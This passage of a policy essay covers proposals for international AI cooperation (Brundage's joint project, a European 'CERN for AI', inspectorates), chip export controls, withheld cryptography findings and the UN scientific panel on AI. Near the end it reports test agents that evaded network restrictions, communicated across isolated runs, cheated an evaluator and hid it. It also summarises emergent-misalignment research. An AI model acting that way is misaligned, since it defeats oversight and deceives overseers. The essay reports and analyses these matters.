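3. They combine computing power, engineers and secret methods to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They distribute the benefits around the world, partly by releasing weaker versions of the AI.

Security comes first because once members have pooled their methods, a thief who broke in could take everything at once. Brundage suggests that America's National Security Agency might regularly test the defences. Managers might also divide up the secret methods so that no single defector knew them all, although he admits this could make it harder for outsiders to trust the project. In the second step, companies would look for flaws in one another's models. Experts, governments and the public would discuss how much danger to accept, for example whether the next advance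 justifies a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

Brundage's main practical argument is that a project far ahead of its competitors could slow down when a problem appeared, while companies with similar capabilities have little time to spare for safety. Brundage acknowledges that the outsiders' capabilities would limit how long the project could wait.

One company might start by committing 1% of its computing power. A second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%, which would limit what either could lose in each round. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have joined. Each company would still need a way to check that the others' contributions were real.

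A single project would also concentrate power, so Brundage wants to keep control over the technology separate from where it is built. Important decisions might need approval from many more groups than routine ones. Randomly chosen people might make some of the important ones, because a government with a secret AI project could otherwise use its vote to slow the other members down. He leaves open how members would share commercial profits and whether they would do any military work.

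Brundage hopes that every country will eventually join, but he wants the United States to lead from the start. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would join early, as would Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are essential to the chip supply. He also wants some partnership with the European Union. He says the question of China "can't be postponed for too long", and sees a serious possibility that China and the United States will both take part if the first step goes well and is transparent.

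This is the least convincing part of the plan. By the time China joined, the United States and its intelligence partners would have designed the security, and the NSA would know its weak points. Brundage recognises that their involvement could make the project look like an arm of the American security state, but sees no better way to secure it. China would also have good reason to feel threatened by a project that aimed to get far ahead of every competitor. Brundage accepts that the plan might fail as the Baruch Plan did. He is somewhat more hopeful because AI began in companies instead of armies, and because advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML.

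The project could hardly work without the United States. If China stayed out, the members could still set safety rules for the American companies and perhaps gain some time. How much time would depend on China's progress, and Brundage expects China may have a competitive chip industry within several years.

### A European laboratory with European members

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has produced the most detailed of these designs, and it needs neither the United States nor China. The centre's first report on the subject, *CERN for AI*, is subtitled "The EU's seat at the table". In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki estimated that Europe would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, on at most five linked campuses, to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

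*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. That is a very large sum for European science but not for the AI industry, where Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. A laboratory that started now would probably need more to be equally competitive, because the leading companies have advanced since the estimate was made.

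The laboratory would aim to develop general-purpose AI that people can trust. Petropoulos and colleagues borrow its structure mainly from ARPA, the American defence research agency behind the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would have wide freedom for five to seven years, after a three-month trial in which they defended their plans to experts. The laboratory could succeed even if only about one programme in ten met its goal. At least a quarter of its resources would go to basic research, such as studying how AI systems reach their answers.

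The laboratory would divide its work into two security tiers. In the lower tier, universities and companies across Europe would do the research, mostly in their own buildings. In the upper tier, the laboratory's own teams would do research with dangerous uses, such as AI for cybersecurity, with very little outside help. The laboratory would publish its models when it was safe to do so and license riskier ones to trusted companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them only remotely.

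The founding members would be the EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members could vote and use upper-tier models, while partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. Applicants might have to meet standards on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. Even a company from a full member state could lose access if it had worrying ties to an untrusted government.

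These rules differ sharply from CERN's.

| Rule | CERN | European blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty between states | EU law, with non-EU countries as members |
| Voting | One vote for each state | Votes could depend partly on each state's investment |
| Results | CERN publishes them or makes them available | The laboratory publishes, licenses or keeps them, depending on the danger |
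| Admitting a state | Every member must agree | A large majority of members, and of founders, would set the policy |
| Expelling a state | Only for failing in its obligations to CERN | Also for leaking technology or deliberately obstructing the mission |

Petropoulos and colleagues prefer to set up a CERN for AI under EU law because a new treaty would take too long. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing organisation, opened ten months after it was proposed, but by the end of 2023 it had managed to recruit only 36 staff.

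Petropoulos and colleagues would also put national political representatives on the laboratory's board, because they think a "politically neutral face" would invite governments to exert influence unofficially. The board would decide strategy and appoint the director, who would run the laboratory day to day. This arrangement makes it clearer who would be in charge and is close to the opposite of depoliticisation, though it still gives the laboratory some insulation from politics.

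Without the United States and China as members, such a laboratory could govern its own models, set the terms on which others use them, and give European regulators a much better understanding of the technology. But the EU's power over American AI companies comes from its market and its AI Act, which regulates AI systems in the EU, and it already has both.

### How cooperation became competitiveness

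Holger Hoos, a German computer scientist, helped to launch a European network of AI laboratories in 2018 whose founders wanted a central hub modelled on CERN. According to Chatham House, Hoos has described a CERN for AI as a "beacon" that would attract talented people from all over the world. European researchers already wanted to keep up with American companies, but they mainly planned a place for scientists to work together.

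By 2024 politicians had taken up the idea for economic reasons. In July of that year Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed pooling Europe's AI resources as CERN had done for physics. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned that Europe could become totally dependent on foreign AI models. Reddel and Pataki then argued that a CERN for AI could win the EU a "multi-trillion euro market share" and might be its last chance to catch up. They suggested that participants could receive dividends from commercial models.

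The governments that founded CERN also had a national interest in it, since they wanted to keep their scientists from leaving for America. But CERN publishes its results, whereas a laboratory meant to give Europe a commercial and strategic advantage has to withhold at least some of them. The Centre for Future Generations still wants international cooperation, but only with countries that Europe trusts.

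The EU has set up something more modest. Its AI Factories are supercomputing centres for start-ups and researchers, with spending on computing capped at €400 million each, enough to buy about 5,000 of the superchips that Reddel and Pataki had in mind. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for much larger "gigafactories", with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". That November the Commission also launched a €107 million pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science. In January 2026 EU governments changed EuroHPC's rules so that it could support the gigafactories.

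Hoos and other supporters of the original idea do not think this amounts to a CERN for AI, because a virtual institute and separate computing centres give scientists no central place to gather. Petropoulos and colleagues consider the AI Factories useful but too small and scattered to develop frontier AI. They add that the factories lack a targeted research strategy and governance suited to increasingly capable systems. The gigafactories would partly solve the problem of size, but more chips would not give the EU a research programme that its members choose together, as CERN's do.

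### Should governments create an inspectorate instead?

Some campaigners for an AI treaty consider all these laboratories a distraction. They want governments to agree first on red lines (things no developer may do) and then to create an inspectorate like the IAEA to check that developers comply. They think making AI safe depends less on further research than on the political will to enforce limits.

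These campaigners object to each kind of laboratory for a different reason. Merging the leading companies might make AI safer, but only if they stopped racing first, which they show no sign of doing. A new public laboratory would probably remain well behind the companies it was meant to rival. Developers could ignore a safety laboratory's findings. Red lines, however, already have some support. In 2024 leading AI companies promised in Seoul to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and at a summit in India in February 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for something like the IAEA.

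The campaigners are probably right that a laboratory built to catch up would do little for safety. They are less convincing about research, because inspectors cannot enforce a limit on dangerous abilities without reliable tests, which someone has to develop. But national AI safety institutes already do some of this work, so the need for tests does not by itself justify a new international laboratory.

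The campaigners also argue from history that governments usually agree on limits before they build the institution to enforce them. Ozone protection fits this pattern fairly well, because governments agreed on a general convention in 1985 and on binding cuts in 1987, which they later tightened. The nuclear case does not fit, because governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, and its inspectors were at work before the treaty gave them their main task.

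Governments could also create both a laboratory and an inspectorate, as Hassabis has urged. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, published a design in which countries would train all frontier models in one international facility and share them under an inspectorate's supervision. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could import enough chips to accumulate large amounts of computing power.

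An inspectorate would need the United States and China even more than a safety laboratory would, because it would mostly inspect their companies. In this design, the countries that control the supply of chips could impose rules on much of the world without China's agreement, but they would need the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips. Their hold over China would also weaken as Chinese companies learned to make advanced chips.

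## How does AI differ from the sciences that rivals have shared?

Accelerator physics was unusually easy for countries to share, and AI lacks nearly all the features that made it so. Most proposals for a CERN for AI nevertheless assume that countries could share AI research much as they shared accelerators.

| Feature | Accelerator physics around 1950 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from use | Decades, if there was any use | Companies often sell a model within months of training it |
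| Ownership | Universities and governments | Mostly private companies |
| Equipment | A single machine that took years to build | Many thousands of similar chips, installed in months |
| Military value | Nobody expected much from large accelerators | Defence ministries already buy it |
| Secrecy | Physicists published results and designs | Companies withhold methods and some entire models |
| Copying | Repeating an experiment took another accelerator | Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model |

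In August 1952, physicists planning CERN's main accelerator visited Brookhaven, the American laboratory that had been Rabi's model. The Brookhaven physicists explained a better way to focus a beam, which they had just worked out. CERN redesigned its machine to reach more than twice the planned energy for roughly the same money, and had it running in November 1959, eight months before Brookhaven's own. Helping a competitor finish first did the Americans little harm, because both laboratories published their findings and neither side could use them against the other.

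AI companies once shared ideas of similar value. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. But when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety.

The companies also have more to lose from a leak than physicists did. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a thief who copies it gets the result of all that computing without paying for it. A competitor without the file can still copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude for distillation.

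A shared AI laboratory would have the advantage that it could be equipped quickly. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. A laboratory with enough money and a willing supplier could therefore be at work within a year or two of its founding, while its members still agreed on its purpose. But chips become outdated quickly. The accelerator that CERN started in 1959 still runs, helping to feed the Large Hadron Collider, while an AI laboratory would have to replace most of its chips every few years to stay near the frontier. Its members would repeatedly have to decide whether to pay for new chips, and they would give up much less accumulated equipment by leaving.

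### Why companies hold the leading models

Language models have improved largely because developers trained them with more computing power, and companies could pay for that because they expected to sell the result. The revenue and investment that one model brings in help pay for the next. Universities have no such income, and few governments have tried to match the companies' spending. Microsoft's planned spending on infrastructure in 2025 was dozens of times CERN's annual budget. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024 to companies, up from 60% in 2023.

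A company can also sell access to a model while keeping the weights to itself. Customers send questions to its data centre and get answers back. This has no real parallel in particle physics, where visiting researchers built many of the instruments and took their data home.

Some of the most capable models are not on sale, because companies test them internally first. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in widely used encryption "while testing unreleased models". VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. An international laboratory without such access would be studying older models, and might not know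 which abilities it was missing.

### What a public laboratory could study without them

Much safety research needs only a model whose weights are public. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The effect was strongest in a model from OpenAI and one from the Qwen family, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. Anyone with a modest number of chips could repeat the Qwen part of the experiment, examine what had changed inside the model, and try to prevent it.

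A public laboratory could also train its own models for study. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model, along with its weights, training data and methods. It was well behind the leading commercial models, but researchers can trace what it learned to its training text, which they cannot do when a model's owner hides the data. Other useful subjects, such as the mathematics of learning or devices for checking what a data centre is doing, need no large model.

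The laboratory could not establish what the newest models can do. Small models may lack the abilities that matter most, such as finding flaws in encryption, and a safeguard that works on a weak model may fail on one capable enough to get round it. Researchers could test commercial models from outside once they were on sale, but the companies could change or withdraw a model at any time. The laboratory would therefore have to rely on the companies to tell it whether a new model was dangerous.

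### How the United States controls the chips

American export controls are the most direct obstacle to sharing the equipment. They cover advanced chips made in the United States and many made abroad with American technology. The United States has expanded these controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that issues export licences, explains in its guidance that since November 2023 the licence requirement has also depended on where the buyer has its headquarters. A sale to a Chinese company's branch in another country therefore needs a licence too.

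The controls allow exporters to ship some advanced chips to China if they get a licence under conditions set out in the Federal Register, but the total for each product may not exceed half of what American customers receive. This cap puts a concern for relative gains into law, because it ties China's supply to that of the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers so that unauthorised users cannot reach the chips remotely.

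The older controls did not cover remote use. A Chinese developer could rent computing power in Malaysia, for example, and train a model there over the internet without importing any chips. The United States tightened the controls with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

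"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Regulators calculate this by multiplying each chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation, then adding up the results for all the chips. By Nvidia's published figures, about 760 of its H100 chips, a model from 2022, would reach the limit. That is less than 1% of what xAI installed in Memphis. Morrison Foerster explain that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several buildings.

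Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, though qualifying American companies there are exempt. The officials' stated fears include AI that helps a country develop weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyber-espionage. The bureau's press release, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

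The same rule formally repealed a January 2025 plan that would have required licences for chip exports worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights. The United States had never enforced the plan. American controls therefore apply mainly to hardware, and companies can generally publish their models' weights.

American export controls on AI chips have slowed Chinese developers less than intended. DeepSeek reported training the model behind its breakthrough of January 2025 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls and which the United States restricted in 2023. The controls would still be a serious problem for a joint laboratory with Chinese members. If the laboratory gave a Chinese company the use of more than a few hundred of the newest chips, its suppliers would presumably need an American licence, regardless of its founding treaty.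 In 1968 the physicists at Serpukhov could replace the laser that the United States refused to release. An AI laboratory could turn to Huawei's chips, but American officials warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's most advanced AI chips anywhere might break American rules.

### What has happened to open exchange

The official framework for scientific exchange between the United States and China has become narrower. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China science and technology agreement in January 1979, and the two governments normally renewed it every five years. It lapsed in August 2024. That December they extended it for five years but limited it to basic research, and the American side excluded work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. The new text also has stronger provisions on sharing data and protecting visiting researchers. The agreement covers cooperation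 between government agencies, so it does not stop professors in California and Beijing from writing a paper together.

American sanctions have also affected academic exchange. In 2019 the IEEE, a large American engineering society that sponsors AI conferences, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban within days after protests. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, said they could not provide services such as peer review to organisations under American sanctions. They linked to a government database that also included companies under much narrower restrictions. A Chinese state-backed scientific association responded that it would stop paying for scholars to attend. The organisers then blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and went back to a shorter list.

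In both cases the organisers had read the law more strictly than they needed to, as NASA's staff did when they turned away Chinese astronomers in 2013. A foundation based in the United States has to obey American sanctions law and has good reason to be cautious. CERN's immunities give it some protection from this kind of pressure, which is a reason to hold scientific meetings under an international organisation. The pressure also comes from China. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

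American and Chinese researchers still write AI papers together. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, though it grew by only 2.1% in 2021. Wired later counted joint papers at one AI conference, NeurIPS. In 2024, 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0%) had authors from institutions in both countries, compared with 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) in 2025.

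Two years of data from one conference are weak evidence of a trend, and counts of joint papers miss the work that companies no longer publish. Still, the figures suggest that academics remain willing to work together in the part of the field that is still open. They also use each other's tools. Wired found Alibaba's Qwen models in 63 of the papers from 2025 with US-based authors.

### Cryptography in December 2026

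Even an established open science can become sensitive quickly, as cryptographers found in 2026. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. Governments once kept most of this work secret. When American academics began publishing new methods in the 1970s, an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing them might break arms export law. The academics carried on, and it became normal to publish a method and invite everyone to attack it.

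Open review has worked well in cryptography. When NIST, the American standards institute, wanted post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand a future quantum computer, it received proposals from 25 countries and let anyone examine them. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before it had become a standard.

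In 2026 AI companies began to find weaknesses in the older encryption methods. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics involved. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December three American government bodies, ONCD, NSA and CISA, announced that companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptography currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* the same day that the NSA had also urged the operators of classified and military networks to move to post-quantum methods faster.

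Accounts differ on whether the government tried to stop the research. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause it and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, without naming a source, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a pause in one narrow field would hardly slow AI as a whole.

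The companies' joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Whatever the NSA asked for, these results are therefore no longer part of open science, at least for now.

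Yet on 30 November Anthropic had published other AI-assisted findings about cryptography, on some of the lattice problems that several post-quantum methods rely on. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, explains that the new attack would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. Anthropic published this result and withheld another cryptographic result within a week, most likely because they differed in how soon somebody could use them.

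Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give defenders time to act. But she opposes slowing the research, because cryptography owes its strength to decades of open inquiry and hostile testing, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She has a commercial interest in the field, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

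Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, so a third group could probably find them too. That is less likely if the discoveries need models that only a few American companies have. In that case, a rival's quickest route may be theft, and a pause would leave less to steal. How long a pause would help depends on how far behind the best Chinese developers are, which outsiders cannot judge that well when both sides keep their best models to themselves.

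Rivals also learn something when a result is withheld. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the underlying mathematics, and that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. A capable rival now knows roughly where to look. The companies had little choice, because people will not replace their encryption unless they are told why.

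### Which part of AI resembles accelerator physics in 1950?

The dangers of AI give rivals a reason to cooperate that they never had in particle physics. An accident at CERN would have been a local problem, but an AI system that escaped its developers' control, or helped criminals break common forms of encryption, could harm every country that relies on computers. American and Chinese banks use encryption based on closely related mathematics, so both governments would gain from better defences. But each would also like to be the only one that knew about a weakness in the other's systems.

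The AI research most like the physics of 1950 studies how models work internally and why their training goes wrong, using models anyone can download. It is some way from commercial use, academics publish most of it, and American and Chinese researchers already work with the same models. Like other safety research, it can also make models more capable, but sharing it is much less risky than sharing the newest models.

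However, this research does not need the kind of shared machine that made CERN necessary. Physicists pooled their money because a big accelerator cost more than most of their countries could pay, whereas a university can study a downloaded model with a few dozen chips. Training frontier models does need a shared machine, but that work is closer to the reactor that Rabi kept out of CERN.

Rabi's boundary was also easier to draw than one for AI would be, because reactors and accelerators are different machines and any visitor could see that CERN had only accelerators. In AI, the same chips can run safety experiments and train more powerful models. A joint AI laboratory would have to limit what people did with its computers, and someone would have to check that they kept to those limits.

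As a middle course that more closely resembles CERN, several countries could jointly train fairly large models from scratch, well below the frontier, and publish everything about them, including the data and copies saved at each stage of training. Most universities could not afford this, and companies have little reason to give away their methods. Apertus suggests that a small rich country can do it on a limited scale. A larger version would give safety researchers in rival countries something to study together, provided its members agreed in advance how capable the models could become before they stopped publishing them.

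## Can scientific bodies on AI stay independent of governments?

A scientific assessment panel is much easier to set up than a joint laboratory, because it needs no advanced chips. Governments have already created one for AI at the United Nations and supported a second assessment outside it. It is difficult to make such work both credible and influential, because people are more likely to believe experts who keep their distance from governments, but governments are more likely to act on findings if they helped choose the questions and accepted the answers. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, considers this the central dilemma for any body that connects science with policy, since too much government involvement can compromise the science and complete isolation can make it irrelevant. Haas's epistemic communities face the same problem, because officials must both trust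 the experts and listen to them.

### How governments approve climate science line by line

The IPCC, founded in 1988, manages the dilemma by giving governments and scientists different jobs. Governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate many of the authors. Scientists assess the research and write the chapters, and governments and outside experts comment on the drafts. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors present, until nobody objects. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, but delegates can remove sentences the authors want to keep.

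Delegates have used this power. Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024), by a researcher who has studied the organisation for 15 years, describes open conflict between scientists and delegates, and whole sections that disappeared from summaries. In 2014, delegates could not agree on material about how emissions differ between richer and poorer countries, so they removed it because time was short, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary for policymakers*. The full report kept the data, but most people read only the summary.

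In return, governments find it harder to dismiss a sentence later if they have accepted it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A: Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters* explains that the IPCC's 2013 and 2014 reports helped inform the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Under the agreement, governments also hold a "global stocktake" of their progress every five years. Bill Hare, head of the research group Climate Analytics, says that IPCC authors answered governments' arguments in person during the first stocktake and helped establish that national pledges fell far short. Kari de Pryck of the University of Geneva cautions that the stocktake is a political process, so the science does not pass directly into its conclusions.

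### The standoff over the next climate reports

The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete a set of reports. Governments also decide when each report appears, and in every earlier cycle they agreed on a timetable within two years. The current cycle began in July 2023, and governments have failed at six meetings in a row to agree on dates for its three main reports.

Governments disagree about whether to finish all three reports before the second global stocktake ends in November 2028. Dozens of countries, including small island states, want the findings in time. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the reports on the effects of climate change and on cutting emissions to come later. They argue that researchers and officials in poorer countries need longer to publish and review the science. De Pryck thinks there is clearly some obstruction, but that some of the concerns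 about inclusion are legitimate.

At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed seven possible timetables to four, two ending in 2028 and two in 2029 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, then suspended the meeting with no agreement on the timetable or the budget. When it resumed online in December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March (Carbon Brief, 2026, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*). Skea had said earlier that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments decided by the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, called the IPCC's upbeat announcement "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

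The procedure also makes full participation difficult for some of the countries it is meant to include. An IPCC meeting in Hangzhou in early 2025 overran by more than 30 hours, and many delegations from small islands and the poorest countries had to leave before the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after most difficult meeting in China*. The United States had pulled out of the meeting a few days before it began, and in January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it was leaving the IPCC.

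Nobody has had to change a scientific finding in this dispute. Drafting has continued, and Skea said in 2026 that the disagreement had not held up the science so far. But governments can make a report less useful just by controlling when it appears. A similar delay would do even more harm to an assessment of AI, because the models it described would be long out of date by the time it came out.

### A UN panel with no plenary

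In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities*, without a vote, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They produce an annual report that is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they can publish thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Their mandate excludes military AI.

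Unlike the IPCC, the panel has no plenary of all member governments to set its rules and approve its text. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the negotiations, recalls that this was contentious. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. The developing countries' position is understandable, since few of them have leading AI companies and their votes at the UN are one of their main ways to influence the technology. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules.

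Governments can still put pressure on the panel because they appoint its members and some of them pay for its work. CERN's members owe contributions under a formula, but the panel depends on existing UN resources and on donations. Its other co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had to ask the General Assembly in June 2026 for money to keep meeting in person. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session that begins in September 2027, before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

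UN officials could also influence the panel. UN agencies compete for money and for control of AI policy, and governments did not want to leave the panel's administration to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from two other UN agencies. According to a 2026 press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together*, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

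### The vote on the members

The United States let the resolution creating the UN's scientific panel on AI pass in August 2025 but demanded a recorded vote on the panel's forty members the following February. The vote was 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

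According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said that the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, but the theory of relative gains makes her objection easier to understand, because the country with the most advanced AI companies has the least to learn from an assessment that every rival can read.

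Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Members formally serve as individuals, but Ukraine clearly did not think this was enough to ensure the expert's independence.

### Experts' ties to companies and donors

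Governments agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of the large technology companies. Yet four of its forty members work mainly at such companies in the United States, according to Oweke. The limits on shared affiliation and nationality mean that the four come from at least two companies and that at least two of them were selected as nationals of other countries.

Company researchers know things about the newest models that outsiders cannot easily find out, so there is good reason to consult them, but less reason to make them full members of a body that assesses their employers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government, but would have allowed up to three specialists with industry ties in each working group. The panel would have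 gained much of the companies' knowledge without giving their employees a vote on the final text.

Candidates for the panel have to disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised the panel because its first report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named the funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund based on technology wealth, but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues do not consider these omissions evidence of capture, and Dignum had herself served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The IPCC also keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The European Medicines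 Agency publishes its experts' forms.

In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed. Such ties would not prove that anybody changed a finding, but publishing the declarations would let readers judge the ties for themselves and would place little burden on the panel.

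### What the panel reported in July and September 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the UN General Assembly appointed its members. The members describe their mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". Their main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. They also say that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but may miss their chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive.

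According to the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin, the members found that AI already reasons at an expert level in mathematics and science, and that the complexity of the tasks it can do doubles every four to seven months. They were less sure whether productivity gains would lead to broader economic growth, or what would happen to jobs. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

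The panel's members still faced pressure to compromise, even though governments were left out of the drafting. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said that members from different countries had agreed remarkably easily on most issues. But forty people who must agree tend to settle near the middle, so she told governments to treat the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Tucker and colleagues would have preferred the report to set out the competing views, since the panel's job includes documenting scientific disagreement. In the report, the panel notes only that no member endorses every point.

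On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It covers events from May to July, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents got round network restrictions, communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

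The panel saw this as a combination that researchers had long warned about: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. It concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is fairly easy to correct. More worryingly, it found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. It reviewed methods used in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but recommended none of them.

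The brief appeared about two months after the incident, which would be impossible under the IPCC's procedures. The panel released it as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. That seems a reasonable trade-off for speed, provided the panel corrects its mistakes openly.
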